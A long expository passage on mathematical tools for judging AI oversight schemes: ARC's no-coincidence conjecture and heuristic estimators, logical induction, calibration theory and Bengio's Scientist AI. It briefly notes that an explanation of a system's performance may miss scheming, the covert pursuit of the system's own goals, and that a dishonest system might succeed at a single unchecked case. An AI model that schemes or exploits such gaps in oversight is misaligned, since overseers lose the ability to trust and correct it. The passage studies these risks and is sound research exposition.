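Take n = 20. About a trillion inputs (2^40) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a one-in-a-million chance (2^-20) of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do it. The chance that none does is

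$$(1-2^{-20})^{2^{40}} \approx e^{-2^{20}} \approx 2^{-1{,}500{,}000}.$$

ARC builds a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. There are fewer than 2^190,000 different circuits of this size, which is too few to expect any of them to have P by chance. (For n = 10, the same calculation predicts that many circuits have P by chance, so the argument only works for larger circuits.) Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

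The conjecture is that a fast program V can recognise such reasons if it gets a hint π:

$$\exists V:\quad \begin{cases}\text{for every } C \text{ with property } P,\ \ \exists \pi:\ V(C,\pi)=1\\[2pt] \text{for 99\% of random } C,\ \ \forall \pi:\ V(C,\pi)=0\end{cases}$$

V must run in polynomial time, and the hint's length must be polynomial in the size of C. The same V must work for circuits of every size, because "there exists V" comes first. Every circuit with P must have a hint that V accepts, but nobody has to be able to find it. For 99% of random circuits, V must reject every hint. For the other 1%, V may accept a hint even if the circuit lacks P.

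Without the allowance for error, the conjecture would imply that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists and ARC think is false. For any circuit with a single yes-or-no output, one can build a reversible circuit that has P exactly when no input makes the original circuit output yes. If V never made a mistake, every circuit that never outputs yes would therefore have a short, checkable certificate of that fact.

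V also has to accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose C leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. There are 2^n settings of those 2n bits that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^-n chance of still ending in n zeros after the scrambling. On average, one does, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind will have P, so V must accept a hint that points out the untouched bits. V's acceptance therefore shows only that P is plausible.

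### What ARC's plan needs

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the procedure ARC hopes to develop. Researchers would monitor an AI system's training, record structure as training adds it, and give the record to an estimator as advice. The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even one too rare to appear in tests. Developers would then train the system until that estimate was low enough. ARC also hopes for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, but has mostly set that work aside for now.

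The plan depends on ARC's belief that some structure in a trained network explains why it fits its training data far better than a random network would. If the no-coincidence conjecture proved false, ARC might doubt this and change direction. But the conjecture is about reversible circuits, and no theorem extends it to trained networks, so a proof would support the plan only by analogy.

Finding the hint is a separate problem. Cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code shows how it works, which is why ARC wants to watch training. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it as advice, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that an explanation of why a system performs well may leave out scheming,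 the covert pursuit of the system's own goals, because scheming adds nothing to performance.

### Who believes it, and how strongly

The main evidence for the conjecture is that mathematicians are good at explaining patterns. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, judged that a significant majority of well-studied numerical regularities have an adequate explanation, even where they have no proof. For example, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1, and mathematicians explained why many decades later. ARC also found that the structure responsible for property P was obvious in the small reversible circuits it looked at, though this is only weak evidence about large ones.

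ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection is that some true statements have no explanation shorter than checking every case. Gödel showed that some theorems have only astronomically long proofs, and critics see no reason why weaker arguments should always be short. ARC replies that a hint need not be a proof, and that its claim covers only coincidences far too unlikely to arise by chance.

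*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* gives another reason for doubt. It shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. At n = 20, a program that errs on less than one random circuit in 2^190,000 errs on none of them. If reducing the error that far took little enough computation, NP would equal coNP. The published argument doesn't show that it does, but anyone confident that NP and coNP differ has to hope that amplification takes too much computation at some point.

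Neither side has published a probability for the conjecture. ARC's researchers say that they believe it, and that an uninteresting reason is more likely to make it true than to make it false. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, calls it "very likely" that a vanishing fraction of random circuits have P, but that is not the conjecture itself. The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026.

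It may stay open. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every lucky circuit. A refutation wouldn't be easy either, since it has to defeat every possible V. But suppose that a forecaster has credence 0.8 in the conjecture, that a true conjecture has a 0.05 chance of ever being proved, and that a false one has a 0.3 chance of being refuted. Then

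$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{settled}) = \frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.3} = 0.4 .$$

Only settled claims count toward a Brier score, so this forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 0.4, half their actual credence. This selection effect can arise whenever one answer is easier to establish than the other.

### Independence as a default guess

V would be a kind of proof checker for arguments weaker than proofs. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed something more ambitious, a heuristic estimator. This program takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, returns a best guess, and revises the guess when given new arguments. If the quantity is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is a credence in the statement.

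The guesses rest on the presumption of independence. Unless some argument shows that X and Y are related, the estimator treats them as unrelated and uses

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For example, SHA-256 is a function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Is there a 256-bit input for which the output is all zeros? Nobody can try 2^256 inputs. But if the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a chance of 2^-256, and the chance that at least one works is

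$$1-(1-2^{-256})^{2^{256}}\approx 1-\frac1e\approx 0.63 .$$

That is a credence in a single claim, and anyone can see which assumptions it depends on.

### Twin primes below a million

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime, which we can use to estimate the number of twin prime pairs below N = 1,000,000. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, each with chance 1/ln N, there would be N/(ln N)² ≈ 5,239 pairs.

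The two events are related, though. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. For each odd prime p, the chance that p divides neither number is 1 − 2/p, where independence would give (1 − 1/p)². The combined correction is

$$2\prod_{p>2}\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2} = 2\times0.75\times0.9375\times0.972\times\cdots\approx1.320,$$

and it raises the estimate to 6,917. The remaining problem is that smaller numbers are prime more often than numbers near a million. Using the chance at each x in place of the chance at N gives the Hardy–Littlewood estimate:

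$$1.320\int_2^{1{,}000{,}000}\frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2}\approx 8{,}248 .$$

The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is too high by 79, or about 1%. If pairs occurred independently at the estimated rate, the count would typically vary by about √8,248 ≈ 91, slightly more than this error.

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 2. The expected number of pairs below N grows without limit as N does, so the heuristic gives the conjecture a credence of 1. But the uncorrected recipe, applied to neighbours x and x + 1, also predicts 5,239 pairs of primes below a million and infinitely many in all, again with credence 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two neighbours is even. As Christiano and colleagues point out, these probabilities cover only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the possibility that someone has overlooked a relationship.

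### Sums of two cubes

The overlooked relationship is obvious for neighbouring primes, but much less so for the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers.

Fix a, and let b run from 1 to a. This gives a sums, all between a³ and 2a³. The same range contains about 0.26a perfect cubes among its a³ numbers. If the sums and the cubes fall independently, the expected number of matches is

$$a\times\frac{0.26\,a}{a^3}=\frac{0.26}{a}.$$

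The expected number of solutions grows without limit as a increases, though very slowly. Christiano and colleagues estimate about 1 solution with a up to 100, 2 with a up to 10,000 and 3 with a up to a million. The heuristic therefore gives credence 1 to the claim that a solution exists.

There are no solutions. A search up to a million finds nothing, which has a probability of only about 5% (e^-3) under the heuristic. After the failed search, a forecaster who began with a credence of 0.05 that some hidden reason rules out every solution should use Bayes' rule to raise it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95), or 51%. The kind of estimator ARC wants would not make this update. It would exclude the cases already checked and still give a probability of 1 that a solution exists, because the expected number of solutions above a million is also infinite. ARC deliberately concentrates on deduction from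 a problem's structure and leaves learning from patterns to theories such as logical induction.

The hidden reason is that an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the credence that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

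Most corrections are much smaller. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance of a solution. As they account for small cases and known correlations, the estimate moves to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and then 2.2%. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the heuristic predicts infinitely many, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The simple heuristic predicts solutions to both Euler's equation and the cubic equation with equal certainty, but only Euler's equation has them.

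### Six properties and a conflict

In these examples a person decided which relationships mattered. A program would need rules, and Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

- A known constant gets its own value as the estimate.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y (linearity).
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is at least 0 (respect for proofs).
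- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Without an argument that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, tracks some of the correlations in a calculation and sets the others to zero. It lacks respect for proofs. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and also between Y and Z. If nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, the method takes it to be 0, and then

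$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=1+4+1-3.6-3.6+0=-1.2 .$$

The average of a square can't be negative, but replacing the negative answer with 0 would break linearity. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an answer of 0.42. However, Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to make such guesses in general.

There may be no complete remedy. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that an efficient estimator can't combine linearity, respect for proofs and estimates that always stay between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. Hardly anyone expects that equality to hold, since it would give computers an efficient way to tell whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. Linearity and respect for proofs are compatible without the 0-to-1 limit, but an estimator might then report a negative credence, such as −0.2.

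### Calibrated over which claims?

None of the six properties requires calibration, and the 2022 paper states explicitly that the estimates need not be calibrated. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, came closer to requiring it. They argued that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on to √120. With no information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are known it is 78, the correct sum. Before learning any of the digits, nobody could have predicted whether the estimate would rise or fall.

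One way to make this precise is to test the estimator G on quantities Y drawn from some distribution D, and require

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim D}[\,Y-G(Y)\,]=0\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim D}[\,(Y-G(Y))\,G(Y)\,]=0 .$$

The errors then average to zero and are uncorrelated with the estimates. Every calibrated forecaster meets both conditions. But even for a simple-looking problem about products of normally distributed variables, Christiano and colleagues showed that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. They also thought the choice of D seemed arbitrary, much like Ben's choice of comparable claims, and did not find a version of the principle that satisfied them.

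### A credence in one scheme

The toy claim about H covers 2^1,000,000 possible opponents, each a million bits long. If each had an independent chance of 2^-999,990 of beating H, about 1,000 would succeed, so the method would give the claim a credence of practically 0. For a credence of 0.9, the average chance would have to be about 0.1 × 2^-1,000,000. Only a structural reason can support a number that small, such as the fact that Bob can always point to a wrong step in some debate protocols. The estimate therefore stays near 0 until somebody finds such a reason, and then it jumps to nearly 1.

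A developer would also have to allow for structure that nobody has noticed. Let h be the heuristic estimate, u the probability that some undiscovered structure overturns the reasoning, and t the probability that the claim is true in that case. Then

$$\text{credence}=(1-u)\,h+u\,t .$$

With h = 1, u = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the credence is 0.95. The heuristic argument supplies h, but u has to come from something else, such as a record of how often similar arguments have failed. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. That estimate doesn't measure how often such arguments reach the right answer.

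ARC's recent work on neural networks tests the estimates themselves. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, with randomly chosen weights. Its method estimates a network's average output from the weights, without running the network on any inputs, and reaches a given accuracy with substantially less computation than random sampling. This is good evidence that independence assumptions work for random weights. Training gives the weights structure, so the result provides little evidence about u for a trained system.

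The estimate also depends on who chooses the arguments. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 300 terms, of which 100 equal +2 and 200 equal −1, so the total is 0. An estimator given these proportions, but not which term is which, assigns an expected value of 0 to each unrevealed term. One debater wants a high estimate and reveals 50 of the +2s, while the other wants a low one and reveals 50 of the −1s. If the estimator adds up the revealed terms and still counts the rest as 0, its estimate is 100 − 50 = 50. Both debaters told the truth and revealed the same number of terms, but each +2 moved the estimate twice as far as each −1. Christiano and colleagues concluded that a robust estimate needs reasonable beliefs about how the arguments were selected, which their estimator lacks.

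## Logical induction: a theory of probabilities for unproved statements

ARC's estimator calculates a probability from the structure of a single problem and ignores how similar problems turned out. Logical induction takes the opposite approach. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated credences as prices in a betting market and required that no efficient program be able to grow rich by trading at those prices. They proved that these prices become calibrated, in several senses, over an infinite sequence of mathematical statements. Anyone evaluating an alignment scheme will have only finitely many statements, so the theorems' exact conditions matter.

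### Earlier attempts

Hacking's 1967 proposal left open what credence to give an implication that the reasoner hasn't yet recognised. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines a random process that assigns credences to such statements. The process picks sentences at random, favouring short ones, and discards any that contradict the earlier picks or already follow from them. The credence in a statement is the probability that the sentences kept eventually imply it. No program can compute these probabilities exactly, because checking for contradictions may never finish, but a program can produce estimates that converge on them.

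Convergence is a weak requirement, though. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program can also end up right about every theorem by starting every statement at a credence of 0, searching through all possible proofs, and switching a statement to 1 when it finds a proof. Until it finds that proof, its credence in a true conjecture is 0.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) wanted evidence to be able to confirm a general claim. If someone learns that 1, 2, 3 and so on all pass a test, their credence in "every number passes" should approach 1. This is the extra rule that Mercier and colleagues examined, named after Haim Gaifman, who introduced it in 1964. Hutter and colleagues proved that probabilities satisfying the rule exist, and that they can also leave room for unproved possibilities. A year later Sawin and Demski proved that no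 program can even approximate such probabilities. Demski's method lacks these better properties and may give poor numbers for as long as a question is open, but it is computable.

### Prices, theorems and traders

Logical induction drops Gaifman's rule and instead requires good credences before a proof is found. The credences are prices in an imaginary market, which posts a price between $0 and $1 every day for each statement of arithmetic. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents is a credence of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a public list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every statement with a proof of at most n characters.

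A trader is a program that responds to the day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It is efficient if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Because most shares haven't paid out yet, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world". A plausible world is a way of labelling all statements true or false that agrees with the theorems listed so far, using only the rules for words like "and", "or" and "not". If T₁ to Tₙ are the trades up to day n, and W(…) is their total value in world W, the trader exploits the market when the set

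$$\bigl\{\,W(T_1+T_2+\dots+T_n)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\,\bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. This means the trader risks a limited amount of money while its possible winnings grow past every limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

A logical inductor can't keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, because a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk.

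Traders can also exploit prices on statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms settle neither A nor B but prove "A or B", and the prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the twenty shares are worth at least $10. A trader who repeats this purchase gains at least $5 each time without any opinion on which statement is true. The two prices must therefore end up adding to at least $1.

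This condition relaxes the standard set by an old argument for the probability axioms. Someone whose credences violate the axioms will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the bettor doesn't can also arrange a sure loss, so avoiding every Dutch book requires logical omniscience. Logical induction considers only efficient bookmakers and tolerates limited losses. Similarly, the probabilities given by Bob, the estimator in prover-estimator debate, have to withstand every test that Alice has enough compute to run. The theorem about Bob gives an explicit error for a finite circuit, whereas a logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, with no limit on how long that takes.

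### How the algorithm finds the prices

The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. This circularity could let a trader exploit the market. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", and a trader who buys it whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. The sentence is true when the trader buys it and false when the trader sells it, so the trader profits at any price.

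Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Suppose that at price p one trader orders 3(0.8 − p) shares of a sentence and another orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 2.8 − 4p shares, which is zero at a price of 70 cents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for many sentences at once. If traders would buy a sentence at any price, its price goes to $1, and they can't gain by buying at that price.

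On day n the algorithm does the following.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list containing every efficient trader.
2. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars and shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget plus past winnings. Each trader enters once with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. It adds up all the orders, multiplying those of the kth trader with budget b by 2^-(k+b).
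4. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^-n dollars in any world.

The combined trader can never gain more than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1. If an individual trader exploited the market, its unlimited winnings would appear in the combined total, reduced by a fixed factor. The other traders couldn't cancel them, because their weighted losses come to at most $2. So no efficient trader exploits these prices.

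The same argument limits what each trader can earn. If a trader's winnings are V, then 2^-(k+b)·V − 2 is at most 1, and so

$$V\le 3\cdot 2^{\,k+b}.$$

For the 20th trader on the list with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If this trader makes 10 cents each time it exploits a pattern, it could do so more than 60 million times before the prices had to reflect the pattern. For the 1,000th trader, the limit is about 6 × 10^301 dollars.

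The paper gives no running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "abysmal". The algorithm searches for prices by brute force. To test one set of prices for m statements, it checks up to 2^m combinations of true and false. With 300 statements, that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of candidate price sets is also enormous, even if prices are limited to whole cents.

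### Learning a pattern before any proof

The forecasting theorems concern a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … where a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. They describe Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth statement on day n.

If every statement on the list is a theorem, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit and start again. It would never risk more than $1 and would earn an unlimited amount, so the prices would not be those of a logical inductor. By another theorem, later prices of the same statements also stay close to 1, with an error that shrinks as n grows.

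The toy oversight claim supplies a list of this kind. Let φₙ be the toy claim restricted to questions n characters long. Each φₙ takes one line to write, and a finite but impractically long computation could settle it. If the toy claim is true, every φₙ is a theorem, so a logical inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, long before anyone could check φₙ.

### Calibration and feedback

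Most interesting lists mix true and false statements. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that each statement is decidable, meaning that the axioms either prove or refute it. They then let a rule choose which forecasts to count. The rule gives the forecast for φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for instance a high weight whenever the price is near 80 cents. The rule has to be efficient and may depend on past and present prices, but only continuously, and the weights must add up to infinity. Write Thm(φᵢ) for the outcome, which is 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if it isn't. The average bias after n forecasts is

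$$\text{bias}_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\bigl(P_i(\varphi_i)-\text{Thm}(\varphi_i)\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

By the theorem on unbiasedness, the bias for every such rule comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the bias converges, it converges to 0. Calibration is a special case. If infinitely many statements get forecasts between 0.79 and 0.81, and the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to a number in that range.

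The "if" is necessary because outcomes can be correlated. Suppose the first statement depends on one unpredictable digit of π, the next 10 statements all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. Each statement is true if its digit is even. A forecaster who can't predict the digits should assign 50% every time. But each group, once complete, makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so the fraction of true statements is then about 90% or more if the group's digit was even and about 10% or less if it was odd. The forecaster will look badly miscalibrated most of the time, and calibrated only while the fraction is passing through 50%. The same could happen with claims about oversight schemes if many of them depended on a single unproved assumption.

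Guaranteeing that the bias goes to 0 and stays there requires feedback. Suppose the rule counts only statements numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is increasing, f(k) > k, and f is itself reasonably quick to compute. The condition is that a computation can settle each counted statement in time proportional to the number of the next one:

$$\text{time to settle }\varphi_{f(k)}\ \le\ C\cdot f(k+1)\quad\text{for some constant }C.$$

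Each counted statement has to be settled before the market prices the next one. If settling the nth statement takes 2ⁿ steps, the rule could count statements 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next would be statement 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Starting from a different number gives a different selection, but every selection that meets the condition is about this sparse.

### Distant digits of pi

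Let φₙ be the statement that the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7. A trader on day n has time polynomial in n, while the known ways of finding this digit take on the order of 10ⁿ steps or more. The trader therefore can't simply look up the answer. (If the statement were about the nth digit, an efficient trader could compute it the same day, and the prices would have to approach 0 or 1.)

Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of statements pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every rule of the kind described above, the fraction of true statements among those the rule selects approaches p. They prove that the prices Pₙ(φₙ) for such a list also approach p. If the distant digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, a logical inductor's credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

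To see why, suppose the price is 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys one share on such a day, waits for a computation to settle the digit, and then buys another. A thousand shares cost $80, and about 100 of them pay $1, for a profit of about $20. The next thousand shares bring about the same profit. If the price were 12 cents infinitely often, the trader could profit by selling instead. The prices of the ten possible digits at a given position must also approach a total of $1, because the axioms prove that exactly one of the ten statements is true.

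Each price goes to 0 or 1 once the computation is finished. Until then, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and, like Ben's forecast of 0.5 for every scheme, no discrimination. If somebody discovered an efficient rule that predicted even one digit in a hundred slightly better than chance, a trader could exploit it and the prices would have to adjust. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no such rule exists for π, and the theorem doesn't prove this. A base rate is therefore the right forecast only for claims that no efficient rule can tell apart.

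The grouped statements that all depended on one digit don't satisfy this definition, because the fraction of them that are true never converges. A stronger version of the theorem covers them by limiting how much weight a rule may place on statements whose answers are still pending. With that restriction, the prices approach 50%, which is the sensible forecast even though it looks miscalibrated.

### Calibration without knowledge

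A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on any sequence of events.

Randomization is essential. Suppose an opponent who controls the weather hears each forecast first and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains. This strategy defeats any fixed procedure whose forecasts the opponent can work out in advance. It fails if the opponent knows the procedure but has to choose the weather before seeing the forecaster's coin toss.

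A simple method is to record how often it rains after each forecast. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of days with a 40% forecast, but on less than 50% of days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Rain would improve the record for 50% and worsen the one for 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather, so the errors in the records grow too slowly to matter.

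In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is, like Ben, as well calibrated as one who is always right. Foster and Hart conclude that the 1998 result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

Logical induction is less open to this objection. Its prices must be unbiased, in the limiting sense above, on every set of statements that an efficient rule can pick out. If a simple program could tell rainy days from dry ones in the example, a trader would use it to bet against the constant 50%. Logical induction also needs no coin tosses, because its traders' bets must vary continuously with prices. The paper on smooth calibration similarly avoids randomness by using a weaker test. It pools nearby forecasts when measuring calibration, so a deterministic procedure can succeed even if an opponent sees each forecast in advance.

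Ordinary calibration also has results for finite numbers of forecasts. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report that known randomized methods achieve an error on the order of 1/√T after T forecasts, and prove that no method can do better in general. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes about a hundred times as many forecasts. Their method converges faster, and without randomness, by letting the forecaster give a narrow interval instead of a single number. But these results assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, which is rarely possible with open conjectures.

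### No guarantee on any given day

Logical induction has no comparable bound. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices are changed on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. The definition therefore doesn't constrain the price of a particular statement on a particular day. Two logical inductors can disagree completely about a conjecture this year, although they must agree in the limit if the axioms prove or disprove it.

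Garrabrant and colleagues show that there is no general way to calculate how long a developer must wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin ε, and compute a day after which the price exceeds 1 − ε if the statement is a theorem. One could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin ε and a day later than the computed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If the statement is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

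This rules out a single formula that covers all statements, but useful bounds may still be possible for restricted kinds of statements. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that the theory still had no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for various tasks.

A lab that wanted a credence in one scheme would also have no way to make a logical inductor focus on statements related to that scheme. Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how much a proved bound on the gaps between primes should raise one's credence in the twin prime conjecture, but their theorems don't provide a figure.

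### What defenders say

Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend anyone to run the algorithm. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. No computer can run this predictor, but its basic idea of combining many predictors, rewarding accurate ones and penalizing complicated ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will also lead to practical methods, and suggest limiting the traders to very fast programs and finding approximate prices by gradient descent. Prices based on weaker traders would reflect fewer patterns. In 2016 they wrote that the usefulness of such a system still had to be tested empirically.

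This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about speed. It doesn't address the lack of a guarantee for any given day, because the theorems would not automatically apply to a practical approximation. Users would have to judge the approximation by its track record, as they would any other forecaster.

Defenders can also point out that before 2016 it wasn't clear whether a single computable procedure could recognise patterns ahead of the proofs, remain calibrated, and have credences that obey the probability axioms in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues derived all three properties from the single condition about traders, which is some evidence that the condition captures something important about good mathematical guessing.

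Later work has mostly extended the idea to new problems. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) applies a similar condition to decisions, including bets on digits of π and games against other agents. Its agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that yield the rewards they predict, so this theory too describes long-run behavior. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way for an AI agent, while a proof search is still running, to update its confidence that another agent will cooperate.

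Claims with several quantifiers are harder to bet on. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses the example "some number is at least as large as every number". This is false, but every finite check would confirm it, because among the numbers up to any limit, the limit itself is the largest. The looser version of the toy claim, in which H needs to win only from some question length onwards, has the same difficulty, and a market on it would have no natural day to pay out.

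### A credence that an oversight scheme is sound

For the toy claim itself, what happens to a logical inductor's prices depends on facts that nobody knows in advance:

| Status of the toy claim | Price of the whole claim | Price on day n of "H wins at length n" |
|---|---|---|
| Provable from the axioms | Approaches 1, with no general way to compute when | Approaches 1 |
| True, but the axioms don't settle it | Converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1 | Approaches 1 |
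| False | Approaches 0 | Depends on how often and how predictably H loses |

Suppose H wins at every length except 5,000. On day 5,000, a logical inductor could give a credence of 0.999 to the statement that H wins at that length. Every theorem would still hold, because one error doesn't affect a limit. For a developer, that one length could be where the dishonest system succeeds. Considering only questions of up to a million characters doesn't help, because the theorems don't restrict the first million credences.

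The calibration theorems could apply to an endless list of claims such as "scheme 1 is sound" and "scheme 2 is sound", if a program generated the list and the axioms settled every item. For the bias to stay near 0, each counted claim would also need an answer before the next one came up. But researchers choose their schemes by hand, have a few dozen at most, and may wait decades for an answer. The claims they settle are also an unrepresentative sample, while the theorems count difficult claims along with easy ones.

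The betting test still works on a small scale. In the earlier example of ten schemes, Cora gave 0.9 to five claims, of which four were true, and 0.7 to the other five, of which one was true. Someone who sold her a $1 share in every claim at her prices would have received $8 and paid out $5. The same trader would have broken even against Ada or Ben. But someone who could tell Ada's two groups apart could buy the first group from Ben at 50 cents a share and sell him the second, for a profit of $3, even though Ben is perfectly calibrated. A lab could run this test on an AI predictor's past credences, but it would have to fix the betting rules before seeing the outcomes, because with only ten claims and enough rules to choose from afterwards, some rule would make money against anyone.

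## The Scientist AI predictor and mathematical statements

Logical induction is far too slow to give a developer a probability. Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit where he directs research, have proposed Scientist AI, a system that developers could train with existing methods and then ask for the probability of any statement, including a mathematical one. Bengio and his co-authors argue that the system's answers approach the right ones as computing power grows. Their results give a developer much less information about answers from a system with limited computing power.

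### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. A theory gets more weight if it explains the data well and is short, and ten extra bits of length cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. If two theories of equal weight explain the data and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the system should give harm a probability of about 50%. Ordinary training might settle on just one of the theories and give an overconfident answer.

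The system is meant to have no goals, so training never rewards an answer for what happens after people read it. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people react foolishly. One planned use is as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

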